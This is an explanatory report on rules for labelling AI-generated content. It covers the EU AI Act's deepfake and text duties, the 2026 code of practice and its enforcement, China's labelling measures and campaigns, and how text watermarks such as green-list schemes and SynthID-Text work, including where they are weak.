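Deployers have to label image, audio or video content only if it is a deepfake. The European Commission divides the legal definition of a deepfake into four criteria, and content must meet all of them.

The first criterion is that the content must be highly similar to its subject, though not identical. The second is that the subject exists, which the Commission interprets to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed. A photorealistic portrait of an invented woman can therefore be a deepfake, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower cannot. The third is that the subject is a person, object, place, event or "entity", meaning an animal or other living thing. This criterion excludes almost nothing, and a separate Commission page for the public omits it, listing three criteria in total.

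The fourth criterion, which decides most hard cases, is that the content must falsely appear to someone to be authentic or truthful. Authenticity is about where the content came from, and truthfulness is about whether what it shows is correct. Whether content meets this criterion depends on how realistic it is, where people will encounter it and who they are likely to be, not on the deployer's intentions. A deepfake needs a label even if only part of the foreseeable audience, such as children, would be deceived, whereas the test for chatbots is whether an average member of the audience would realise they are talking to an AI.

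In one of the European Commission's examples, an advertisement may show a real car against an AI-generated landscape without a label, as long as viewers get a correct impression of the car. If AI makes the product itself look better than it is, the picture is a deepfake, so a hotel that invents a sea view would have to label its picture. In films, AI-generated backgrounds and special effects usually need no label, because audiences don't expect them to be real, but a digital replica of a dead actor does need one.

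If a work is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, its maker still has to disclose a deepfake, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The ordinary rule applies if the audience might not realise that a work is satire. A work that both informs and entertains is treated as informative. Reed Smith note that every advertisement among the Commission's examples needs the standard label, so advertisers have little room to call their work creative.

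The broad reading of "existing" closes a loophole, since a fake witness to a crime can mislead people even if no such person exists. But it also means that much of the photorealistic AI imagery a business publishes could qualify, and the deployer has to judge each case. A cautious business might label everything, including harmless pictures, and the label would then be less useful to viewers for identifying the pictures that matter.

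### Text and the editor's exemption

The labelling duty for text is narrower. It applies to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, including politics, health, the environment and consumer safety. It covers a weather service's AI-written storm warning, but not a fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user. It also doesn't cover ordinary advertising copy, unless the copy makes claims about something like health or sustainability.

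Even then, the publisher can leave out the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission has tried to prevent token reviews by specifying that the reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, with fact-checking as a minimum. Correcting the grammar, having an editorial policy, or having a second AI system check the first is not enough. The publisher must also make it easy to find the name and contact details of whoever is responsible.

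This exemption makes sense if the label is meant to warn readers about text that nobody has checked, but much less sense if readers have a right to know that a machine wrote what they are reading. A newspaper could use AI to draft every article and, as long as its editors checked each one properly, never tell its readers.

### Three examples

Suppose a man uses a commercial generator to make a video of his town's mayor taking an envelope of cash, posts it as a prank, and three million people see it. The video meets all four criteria for a deepfake, but Article 50 doesn't require anyone to label it. The European Commission lists deepfakes that private individuals spread on social media as an example of exempt personal use, and the size of the audience makes no difference. People who share the video and television stations that show it aren't deployers, because they did not use the AI system.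 The platform isn't a deployer either, although the largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act. The man would become a deployer only if he regularly earned money from such videos or made them as part of some other professional activity.

The generator's provider must still mark the video, but this safeguard is weaker if the man runs a downloaded model on his own computer. Article 50 covers open-source generators that are complete AI systems, but not bare models or other components. The Commission can only encourage the developers of those components to build in a mark. Other laws, such as defamation law, still apply to the video.

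The second case is a newspaper article about a town council's budget. A reporter has a chatbot write the first draft. An editor checks the figures against the council's documents, rewrites two paragraphs and approves the article, and the newspaper's website names the publisher as responsible, so the article needs no label. If the newspaper's software then uses AI to shorten the approved text for its app, the exemption no longer covers the shortened version, because the AI made a substantive change after the editor's review. The newspaper must label that version or have someone review it again. If the newspaper illustrates the article with a realistic AI-generated picture of the council in session, the picture needs a label even if the editor reviewed it, because the exemption covers only text.

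The third case is a political party's campaign video in which an AI-generated version of a rival politician gives a speech promising to close hospitals. The party can't claim the personal-use exemption, which is only for individuals, and the same duty covers volunteers who make videos on the party's behalf. A fake speech by a politician is one of the Commission's own examples of a deepfake. The party would probably call the video satire. That could work for an obvious caricature, but a campaign video that also gives voters information about the rival's policies needs the standard label. The label must appear at the start, and again later if viewers are likely to join partway through.

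The party has two ways around the duty. It could hire an advertising agency and leave all decisions about AI to the agency, which would then be the deployer and have the duty to label. Or it could edit real footage of the rival without AI so that a quotation seems to mean its opposite. That video may mislead voters just as badly, but Article 50 does not require a label on it.

### The code of practice

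The code that the European Commission published in June 2026 sets out more concretely what companies should do. According to the Commission, six independent experts led the drafting, and more than 187 participants from industry, universities and civil society took part. The code has one section for providers and another for deployers. In the provider section, "will" marks measures that signatories must carry out to comply, while "encouraged" and "may" mark optional ones.

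The code normally requires both signed metadata and a watermark, but one layer is enough for plain text and for some closed products whose output cannot leave the device. Providers may later switch to a single technique if they can show a regulator that it works at least as well. They must try to preserve metadata already in files that users upload, and must prohibit users from deliberately removing it, though for open-source systems a warning in the documentation is enough.

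Detectors must normally be free and open to the public if the public may see the content. The European Commission allows a provider with fewer than a million monthly users to charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators always get free access. Providers can restrict detectors for plain text to verified experts until the technology improves, because these detectors may give misleading results. A teacher or voter with a suspicious paragraph may therefore have no official way to check it. Providers must also delete uploaded files after checking them and let users download a signed copy of the result.

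Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection interoperable (Delbianco and colleagues; Reed Smith). Until then, someone checking a suspicious picture may have to try several companies' detectors.

The code offers deployers an optional EU icon, in three variants, for visible labels. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that deployers may instead use an equivalent label, or a spoken disclaimer for audio-only content. People need to learn a common icon's meaning only once, but that advantage shrinks if many deployers choose their own labels.

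By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section, with 56 signing both. The providers include large AI companies, the image generator company Black Forest Labs and the avatar company Synthesia. Many of the deployers are advertising agencies, consultancies and small news sites, and none is recognisably a political party. The European Commission's list did not include Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, HeyGen, Midjourney, Suno, TikTok or xAI. Companies that haven't signed are not necessarily breaking the law. Adobe, for instance, is one of the companies behind Content Credentials.

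Signing doesn't prove compliance either. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and the code isn't one of them. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed the code as adequate on 8 and 9 July 2026. But the Commission wrote in its opinion, quoted by Reed Smith, that following the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A regulator could still find that a signatory's watermark fails the law's requirements.

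Signatories of the code get more favourable treatment. The European Commission will focus on whether they have kept to the code, and regulators may reduce a fine because of it. Companies that haven't signed must show in other ways that they comply with the Act, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information.

### Who enforces the rules

National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products meet EU rules, do most of the enforcement. The European Commission's AI Office is responsible where one company provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, so it supervises many of the largest chatbots and generators. It also covers AI systems built into the largest platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. These authorities can act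 on their own initiative, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority.

The maximum fine for a company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. If the owner of the local news page with the fake bridge collapse takes in €200,000 a year, the fine can't exceed €6,000.

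Enforcement is at an early stage. Poland's AI office began work on 28 October 2026, with powers to inspect companies, order them to fix problems, stop the use of a system and impose fines. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes it as the first fully established national AI enforcement body in the EU. If so, the duties on deployers had applied for almost three months before any country had fully set up a new body to enforce them, although some countries may rely on existing regulators. Regulators have been able to enforce the marking duty on existing generators only since 2 December. Technical standards for marks are still being prepared, according to 凤凰网, so regulators have no agreed measure of how well a mark should work.

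On the same day as the marking deadline, the EU banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, instead of requiring a label on the images. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

### Compliance so far

The best baseline from before the rules applied is the 2025 survey *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, which found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% of 50 widely used image generators. Visible labels for deepfakes were even less common. Most of these generators were not adequately marking images voluntarily, so a legal duty could make a large difference.

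The first evidence from after 2 August 2026 is about detectors. *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports a test that Indicator, a publication covering online deception, ran with the human rights organisation WITNESS. They chose thirteen companies with enough traffic to fall under California's law, which also requires a public detector and applies to generators with at least a million monthly users. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the audio companies ElevenLabs and Suno. Indicator found detectors for six of the thirteen. After 243 tests, it concluded that only one of those detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator.

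Indicator published these results on 12 August, when generators already on the EU market still had almost four months to comply with the marking and detection duty. The missing detectors were therefore a likely breach of California's law but not necessarily of the EU's. Counting only perfect detectors is also a harsh measure, because it treats a detector that missed one image the same as one that missed them all. A company can mark its output without offering a public detector, so the test doesn't show how much content carried a mark.

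Still, these are among the companies best able to comply, and they had known about the original August deadline for two years. Seven of the thirteen were not on the list of signatories in November, but these aren't necessarily the seven for which Indicator found no detector. TikTok, for example, hadn't signed, but EBU Spotlight (2026), a service of the European Broadcasting Union, names it among the companies that had recently introduced detectors. Repeating the test after 2 December would give a much better indication of whether the EU's rule is working.

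### Where box-ticking is easy

Six of the thirteen companies in Indicator's test had a detector, but only one company's detector recognised all of that company's own images. The pass rate therefore depends on how much a regulator checks, as it does for calorie labels on English restaurant websites.

The marking duty is the most exposed to this problem because outsiders can't easily check whether the marks work. Until recognised benchmarks exist, the European Commission lets signatories demonstrate compliance through their own documented tests, which a regulator may review. A provider could add both marks, publish a detector and file a favourable test report even if its marks disappear in ordinary use. Nemecek and colleagues raise this concern about text watermarks such as the one Anthropic introduced for Claude in August 2026. They argue that nobody outside the companies can verify most of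 the companies' claims about their watermarks, and that without independent audits watermarking could become an "empty compliance ritual". Their criticism applies less to images, because anyone with a public detector can generate a hundred pictures, compress or crop them, and count how many the detector still recognises.

The editor's exemption is also open to box-ticking, because publishers carry out the required review internally. The Commission's standard for that review is demanding, but readers can't tell a checked article from an unchecked one, and neither carries a label that would prompt them to ask. A regulator would have to request drafts and editing records, and would first need some reason to suspect that particular publisher. Publishers who review nothing have the most to gain from claiming the exemption, and the public may see no sign of their editorial control beyond a name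 on the website's contact page.

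## China's labelling measures

China's labelling rules took effect eleven months before the EU's and, unlike Article 50, also bind platforms.

Two documents contain the rules. The central government's Measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other agencies issued in March 2025, divide the duties among AI services, app stores, platforms and users. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies how to make the labels (国家市场监督管理总局、国家标准化管理委员会, *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法*, 2025). According to Qian's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), an Oxford China Policy Lab analysis, it is the country's first mandatory standard on AI.

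The duty to label is older than either document, and Qian traces it to 2019 rules on audio and video made with deep learning. Rules from 2021 required platforms to add a label when they found unlabelled synthetic content. Rules from 2022 extended labelling to text and images and separated visible labels from hidden ones. All of these rules remain in force. Comparing Chinese platforms before and after September 2025 would therefore show the effect of more precise rules and stricter enforcement, not of having a labelling law at all.

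### Visible labels and hidden metadata

AI services must add metadata to every file they generate, but they need a visible label only where the content might confuse or mislead the public. The rules do not clearly define what counts as confusing. The visible label goes at the beginning, middle or end of a text, in a conspicuous place on an image, and on the opening screen of a video or around the player. Any downloaded file must contain the label too. The standard adds measurable requirements, such as the size of the label on an image. For text, a service can use a small "AI" in the corner. Yu Yonghe, the CAC official whose article Geopolitechs translated, compares this to the TM sign on a trademark.

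Unlike the EU code, the Measures only encourage AI services to add a watermark. According to Yu, this is because watermarks are robust but complex, and many small and medium-sized websites lack the technical capacity for them. The Chinese system is therefore simpler to comply with, but its hidden layer is easier to lose.

### Who has to do what

An AI service must explain its labelling methods in its user agreement. It must also submit material on labelling when it registers its algorithm or undergoes a safety assessment, so the regulator can examine the labels before most people have used the product. App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check its labelling material.

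Platforms must check metadata and give uploaders a way to declare AI content. The notice they show depends on how strong the evidence is that the content is AI-generated.

| Category | What the platform has found | What the notice tells viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Metadata identifying the file as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| Declared | No such metadata, but the uploader says that it is AI-generated | The content may be AI-generated |
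| Suspected | Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

In all three cases, the platform must also add its name or code, a reference number and information about the content's status to the file's metadata. This helps the next platform recognise the file, but if a platform wrongly guesses that a human-made picture is AI-generated, that guess could stay in the metadata when the picture is posted elsewhere.

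Qian and Yu disagree about whether platforms must search for AI content that nobody has marked or declared. Qian writes that platforms must actively detect it, while Yu writes that the system does not make detection mandatory, to keep costs down. The Measures fit Yu's account better because they specify what a platform must do once it has detected traces of AI, but not how thoroughly it must search for them. Neither the Measures nor the standard sets a minimum accuracy for detection.

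People who post AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. The Measures also forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so.

### The lawful route to unlabelled output

Article 9 of the Measures allows users to ask a service for output without a visible label. An illustrator, for example, may be willing to disclose the use of AI but not want a label across the artwork. The service may agree if its user agreement sets out the user's duty to label and it keeps the logs for the required six months. The metadata must stay in the file.

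The exemption moves responsibility for the visible label from the company to the user. If the illustrator posts the picture without declaring it, the platform should still find the metadata and add a notice. If the metadata is gone, the platform can rely only on its own detection.

The Measures contain no rules on price, and some companies have made the exemption part of what they sell. Qian compares three services from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Dreamina, which generates images and videos, puts visible labels on free users' output but not on paying users' output. Dramart, a tool for making short videos, directs users to the unlabelled option and explains the legal requirements. Seedance 2.0, a service for customers abroad, leaves visible labels off by default, and people in China can reach it through a virtual private network.

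Charging for unlabelled output does little to keep it from people who want to deceive, since a fraudster who expects to profit can pay as easily as a designer with a legitimate use. But a paying customer is probably easier to trace than an anonymous free user, especially if the service keeps logs. Selling the exemption may therefore weaken efforts to inform viewers more than it weakens traceability.

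### Enforcement against missing labels

The CAC acted against mobile apps first. In November 2025 it issued warnings and orders to fix problems, and had apps removed from app stores, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*.

In February 2026 the CAC said it had penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in an action against AI content without proper labels. The violations included fabricated stories, impersonation of public figures and invented incidents, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). The figures therefore include posts that would probably have been penalised even if labelled.

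RedNote, a social media platform also known as Xiaohongshu, responded by announcing that it would label undeclared AI content and restrict its distribution (TMTPost, *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The restriction could slow the spread of fakes, but it also gives dishonest uploaders another reason to avoid detection.

The April 2026 action concerned only labelling and targeted products rather than people who post. The CAC found that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI content effectively: the video editor CapCut, the character-chat app Catbox, and Dreamina. According to Jiang (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, local authorities summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problems, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. The CAC described the failures only in general terms, so it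 is unclear whether they included Dreamina's paid option.

How severely the penalties affect companies is also hard to judge, because the CAC gave no details of them, according to *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (Chen and Cash, 2026). The Measures set no fines and leave punishment to other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. By contrast, a company can work out the maximum fine from the EU's AI Act.

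### Campaigns with wider targets

The larger totals often cited in reports on Chinese AI labelling come mostly from campaigns that also targeted other violations. In May 2026 the CAC announced that it had penalised more than 98,000 accounts. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* attributes all of these penalties to unlabelled AI content, but *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (Li, 2026) lists other violations too. Some accounts had posted AI videos without a label, while others had published news without naming a source or passed off acted scenes as real.

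Another campaign covers all short videos. In March 2026 the CAC acknowledged that inconsistent standards across platforms had let AI-generated and staged videos go unlabelled. *China's internet regulator announces new video standards* (Yang, 2026) reports that six large platforms had by then updated the labels on about 600,000 existing videos. In May the CAC ordered platforms to make uploaders choose a label before publishing. *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (Xinhua, 2026) lists the options as fictional or dramatised content, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted content, personal opinion and "no label required".

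The CAC's July progress notice, reproduced in full in 央视新闻's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026), covers errors in any of these labels. The cases it describes are acted scenes presented as real life, such as a Bentley owner rescuing stranded newlyweds, and none involves AI. Platforms corrected or added labels about 1.275 million times in roughly two months, but the notice does not separate AI labels from the rest.

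The largest totals come from a campaign against AI misuse that began in April 2026. Its first phase covered poor labelling, unregistered models, weak safety filters and the poisoning of AI training data, according to 网信中国's *中央网信办专项行动* (2026). The second phase focused on harmful content. The CAC's notice, in 中国网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), describes seven groups of cases, none of which has a missing label as the stated offence. The cases include vulgar AI remakes of classic novels, fake videos of public figures embracing, and disturbing cartoons of children. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) gives the same totals as the notice.

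| Reported in 2026 | Content removed | Accounts penalised | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | 543,000 items | 13,421 | Unlabelled AI content, including fakes | TechNode |
| 3 May | No total reported | 98,000 | Missing sources, missing AI labels, unmarked fiction | Li |
| 13 May | 520,000 short videos | 68,000 | Illegal short videos since January, including staged ones | Xinhua |
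| 6 July | 6 million items | 26,000 | AI misuse, first phase | 网信中国 |
| 10 July | 241,000 short videos | 21,000 | Breaches of the short-video labelling rules | 央视新闻 |
| 2 September | 5.61 million items | 49,000 | AI misuse, second phase | Xinhua |

Only the February row is mainly about AI labels. The others may overlap, so adding them up would be misleading.

### Why removals do not measure coverage

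People in China upload more than 130 million videos a day, according to Qian. The 543,000 items removed in the February action equal about six minutes of uploads, and the 5.61 million in the September total equal about an hour. The comparison is rough, since the removals include text and images and most uploads presumably don't break any rule, but it shows that these campaigns remove only a small share of what is uploaded. Qian makes a similar comparison with 960,000 removals. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) shows that this figure comes from a campaign in April to June 2025, before the Measures took effect.

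Even a much larger number of removals would not show how much AI content has a label. An announcement that platforms had removed 500,000 unlabelled AI videos would be the same whether they had missed 100,000 others, in which case the rules are working well, or 100 million, in which case the rules are working badly. Removals also rise when inspectors work harder or look for more kinds of violation, so an increase from one campaign to the next doesn't mean that compliance has changed.

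Yu reports that by early 2026 the main platforms had added notices to more than 220 million items, or about 1.8 million a day over four months, but calculating coverage would also require the number of AI-generated posts that should have had a notice. The nearest published figure is in Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), which reports that more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips were made in 2025, 14 times as many as the year before. That averages about 5.5 million a day, but it leaves out text and images and includes clips that nobody posted.

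Such growth can also hide real progress. If coverage rose from 50% to 90% while the amount of AI content grew 14-fold, the number of unlabelled items would still almost triple. Viewers could then see more unlabelled fakes even though the rules had become far more effective.

### What observers have found

Unlabelled AI videos were still easy to find nine months after the rules took effect. Qian cites a researcher for the publication ChinaTalk who found many on RedNote in February 2026. Qian also reports finding many more on RedNote and WeChat's video channels in early June, after the CAC had started its AI campaign. Neither took a random sample, so their observations don't establish what share of AI videos lacks a label.

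In June, reporters from the state broadcaster tried to post videos on the 12 platforms that had piloted the compulsory short-video labels. Ten required them to choose a category, but JD and Baidu's publishing platform let them post without choosing, according to 央视新闻's *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026). This is a good result for a month-old order, but it shows only that most of these platforms require a choice. Someone who wants to pass off an AI video as real can choose "no label required", which viewers never see. Honest uploaders may also have trouble with AI-generated advertisements, which fit two categories although the order asks for one.

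When uploaders don't declare AI use and the metadata is missing, platforms depend on software that estimates from the content whether AI was used. Qian cites research in which commercial detectors recognised 91% of fully AI-generated images but only 55% of real images that AI had partly altered. Other detectors lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from newer generators.

Detectors also flag content made without AI. RedNote and Weibo users complain that platforms have flagged posts they wrote themselves, often when they followed a popular template. Digital artists find "may contain AI" notices on their own drawings, and some have started to livestream their work to prove that a person made it. There is no published error rate, but if 120 million of the 130 million daily videos were made without AI, a detector that was wrong about 1% of them would flag 1.2 million a day. On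 a platform that restricts undeclared AI content, a wrongly flagged artist may lose credit for the work and part of their audience.

Tools and paid services that remove visible labels or metadata are widely available, although the Measures ban them. Qian argues that false positives and evasion reinforce each other, because people whose own work keeps getting flagged look for ways to avoid detection, and their methods make detectors less accurate. The rules also can't reach most generators abroad, so people can post output from those generators in China without the metadata the Measures require.

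Platforms' business interests seem to matter as much as the law. RedNote handled more than a million cases of AI-related misconduct from January to April 2026, which Qian considers well beyond what the state requires. These included over 800,000 AI-run accounts and nearly 150,000 fake posts. RedNote has its own reason to act because it depends on users believing that they are talking to other people, while a platform that earns money from any kind of traffic has less reason to do so.

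### The authorities' case

Yu's evidence is strongest for the companies that make the content. In the first four months, major services such as Doubao, DeepSeek and Qianwen labelled more than 150 billion pieces of text, images, audio and video, and gave users more than a billion files containing labels. Most of the 150 billion are probably chatbot answers seen only by the person who asked. Still, labelling on this scale suggests that a mandate can get large, identifiable companies to build labels into their products quickly. The April action shows, however, that some of those labels were inadequate.

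Some evidence also suggests that people see the labels. One month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of respondents in an official survey had clearly noticed more labels on social media, news sites and video platforms, and 60% thought the labels alerted them effectively and helped them identify AI content. The survey came from the secretariat of the committee that issued the technical guidance for the labels, and it recorded opinions without testing whether respondents could tell AI content from real content. It is therefore stronger evidence that the rules serve people's right to know than that they prevent deception.

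Yu adds that labels help to settle intellectual property disputes, identify forged evidence and prevent refund abuse in online shops. These benefits of traceability are plausible, but Yu gives no figures for them. He also calls for a move from "basic implementation" to "comprehensive and standardized implementation", which suggests that the CAC itself regarded the work as unfinished.

Neither Yu nor Qian cites a before-and-after comparison to support the claim that labelling has left less room for false information. Platforms hold much of the data needed for one. In a report on the first year of the Measures, the video platform Douyin (抖音, 2026) described moving the declaration button to the first upload screen, prompting uploaders when a file's metadata indicates AI, and letting viewers report missing labels. It did not publish the share of AI videos that carried a label, or how often its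 detectors were wrong.

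## Watermarks in AI-generated text

A watermark stays in a chatbot's text when someone copies it, while a visible label is easily lost. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) lists watermarking as one of five groups of methods for marking and detecting AI text. It is the one that the EU's code of practice requires.

### A hidden signal in word choices

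A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Many picks hardly affect the meaning. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the sentence "The weather today was cold and…" could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermark uses a secret key to influence such picks, and a detector with the same key can look for the resulting pattern.

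The easiest method to understand is the green-list scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Before each token, the software combines the key with the previous token to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then raises the model's scores for all green tokens by a fixed amount, so the model picks them more often than it otherwise would. The lists change at every step, so the model doesn't favour any particular word throughout the text. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

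The detector turns that count into a score:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

T is the number of tokens in the passage, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share that would be green by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the standard deviation, or the typical size of random variation in text without a watermark.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step (γ = 0.5) and a passage of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones, 30 more than the 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. If human writing behaved like a series of coin tosses, about 11 in a million human-written passages would score that high.

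In a passage of 25 tokens, about the length of a short text message, the same 65% share of green tokens gives a lower score of 1.5. About one in fifteen human-written passages would score at least as high. At this share, z equals 0.3 × √T, so a passage has to be four times as long to double its score.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4, at which about 3 in 100,000 unmarked passages would be false positives. A passage of 16 tokens can reach it, but only if every token is green, which would severely restrict the model's choice of words. If 65% of tokens are green on average, it takes about 178 tokens. The share varies from passage to passage, so about four in ten marked passages of 200 tokens would still fall below the threshold. The EU code's cut-off of 200 tokens is therefore close to the shortest length at which a watermark of this strength is useful.

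Unlike coin tosses, token scores in real text can also depend on each other. If a passage repeats a phrase, the detector may count the same coincidence several times. Delbianco and colleagues recommend that providers measure how strongly the scores of nearby tokens depend on each other, because 200 related scores provide less evidence than 200 independent ones.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

The green-list scheme makes some words likelier than the model intended. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Google uses in Gemini, can avoid this by changing only how the software makes the random pick. It works as follows:

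1. The model calculates its probabilities as usual.
2. The software draws several candidates at random according to those probabilities. A likely token may come up more than once.
3. It uses the key and the preceding tokens, generally four of them, to give every candidate a score that looks random. In a simple version the score is 0 or 1.
4. The candidates compete in pairs. The higher score wins, and the software settles ties at random. The winners go on to another round with new scores until one token is left.

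The detector recalculates the scores for each token in a passage and averages them. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text, because the watermarking process favored tokens with higher scores.

The strength of the signal depends on how much choice the model had. Let C be the probability that two random draws produce the same token. If they do, there is nothing to choose between, and the winner has a score of 1 half the time. If they differ, at least one of the two has a score of 1 three-quarters of the time. After a single round, the chance that the winning token has a score of 1 is therefore

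½ + (1 − C)/4.

If "overcast" and "grey" are the only candidates and equally likely, C is 0.5 and the chance is 62.5%. If the model gives one word a 99% probability, C is about 0.98 and the chance is 50.5%, compared with 50% for unmarked text. A passage needs about 256 tokens to reach a z of 4 at 62.5%, but about 160,000 at 50.5%, which is the length of a long novel. Extra rounds can strengthen the signal, but not where the model has only one candidate word.

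The scores look random to anyone without the key, so in the setting the designers call non-distortionary, each word is chosen on average as often as it would be without the watermark. A stronger setting shifts the probabilities, as the green list does. Even the non-distortionary setting has a small drawback, because answers to the same prompt become more alike when the key stays the same.

Google compared nearly 20 million live Gemini responses with and without its SynthID-Text watermark and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Google ran the test itself and published only aggregate results. Google has released SynthID-Text as open-source software, so outsiders can at least test it on other models.

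### Predictable text

Code is the most important kind of text in which the model has little choice, since a wrong symbol can stop a program from working. Anthropic gives the simpler example of "2 + 2 =", after which only one token makes sense. Comments and variable names leave more choice, but a program still carries a weaker watermark than an essay of the same length. The European Commission's guidelines exempt source code from marking, so this weakness matters less for the law. Short factual answers and sums are also hard to watermark, but they have no such exemption.

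Developers can also make text more predictable by lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how random its choices are. At zero, the model always takes its most likely token, so the key can't affect the choice. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text from six of its older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature or two related settings.

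### Rewriting and translation

Replacing a word removes its own contribution to the score and also disturbs the next few, because the detector needs the preceding tokens to reconstruct each one. Delbianco and colleagues work out the loss for a simple case, in which an editor who doesn't know the key replaces each token with probability δ. If each score depends on the token itself and the h tokens before it, the share of the signal that survives is

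(1 − δ)ʰ⁺¹.

SynthID-Text usually bases each token's watermark on the four preceding tokens, so replacing one token in ten leaves about 59% of the signal, and replacing one in four leaves about 24%. With one in four replaced, a passage that originally scored 4.2 would score about 1.0, which is not evidence of a watermark. The detector would need about 18 times as much text to recover the original score. In their own simulation, Delbianco and colleagues found that a text of about 200 tokens may be too short for a firm conclusion after ordinary editing.

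In OpenAI's tests of its own text watermark, detection also fell sharply, to 17% of marked passages, after a quarter of the words had changed, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. The company had set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked text.

Watermarks can withstand much more editing in long texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a text of 1,000 tokens, all of them green, in which someone changes 200. In their scheme, each change can turn at most two tokens red, the changed token and the next one. That leaves at least 600 green tokens and a z-score of at least 6.3. Anthropic says its watermark probably survives light editing, which is therefore plausible for a report but doubtful for a social media post. A complete rewrite removes the watermark from a text of any length, as Anthropic accepts.

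Translation removes the mark too, because it replaces every word. EU law doesn't require a watermark on translations, but Claude adds one to those it produces. This closes part of the gap in the EU's rules, but only for people who use Claude. It also means that an article written by a person and translated by Claude carries the same mark as one Claude wrote itself.

### What the impossibility results prove

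Two mathematical results often come up in arguments that watermarking is hopeless. Both are narrower than that.

*Watermarks in the Sand*, by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, proves that an attacker can remove any watermark that doesn't lower the quality of the text, without knowing the key. The attacker must be able to judge whether a text is still a good answer and to produce random rewrites that usually keep its quality. This works because a detector with few false positives has to treat most of the possible good answers as unmarked, so an attacker who keeps moving from one good answer to another will eventually reach an unmarked one.

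The assumptions are fairly realistic for anyone with access to a second capable language model, which can roughly do both jobs. But a person with such a model could have used it to write the text instead. The proof rules out a watermark that nobody can ever remove. As Delbianco and colleagues stress, it does not show that every watermark in use is worthless, and it does not apply to the many people who do not try to remove one.

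The second result, from Sadasivan and colleagues, is about telling two kinds of text apart. Let d measure how different human and machine text are, from 0 if they are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. Take one machine text and one human text at random. For any detector, the probability that the machine text gets the higher score is at most

½ + d − d²/2.

If the total variation distance (d) between AI and human text is 0.5, the best possible detector ranks an AI-written passage as more likely to be AI than a human-written one 87.5% of the time. If d is 0.1, the figure is 59.5%, only slightly better than guessing. As models learn to write more like people, d shrinks, which lowers the limit on how accurate detectors can be when they look for the natural traits of AI writing. A watermark makes d larger for whoever holds the key. The limit still applies, but it becomes severe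 only once editing has removed most of the difference the watermark created.

### What a match can show

A match is evidence that a particular company's model processed the text. Anthropic acknowledges that its detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. The absence of a match shows even less, as it does for images. People can run many open-weight models on their own computers and leave out any watermark the developer supplies.

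Human drafts that AI has edited are the most disputed case. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, reported that Claude's watermark flags text the model has only proofread, which the Act exempts. Anthropic said the next day that the mark applies only to words Claude chooses, so a few corrected commas may leave too little to detect. This fits how the watermark works, because a model copying someone's sentences has almost no choice of words. A heavier edit gives it more choice, and at some point the human author's text will test positive. Nemecek and colleagues found no published figure for how often this happens.

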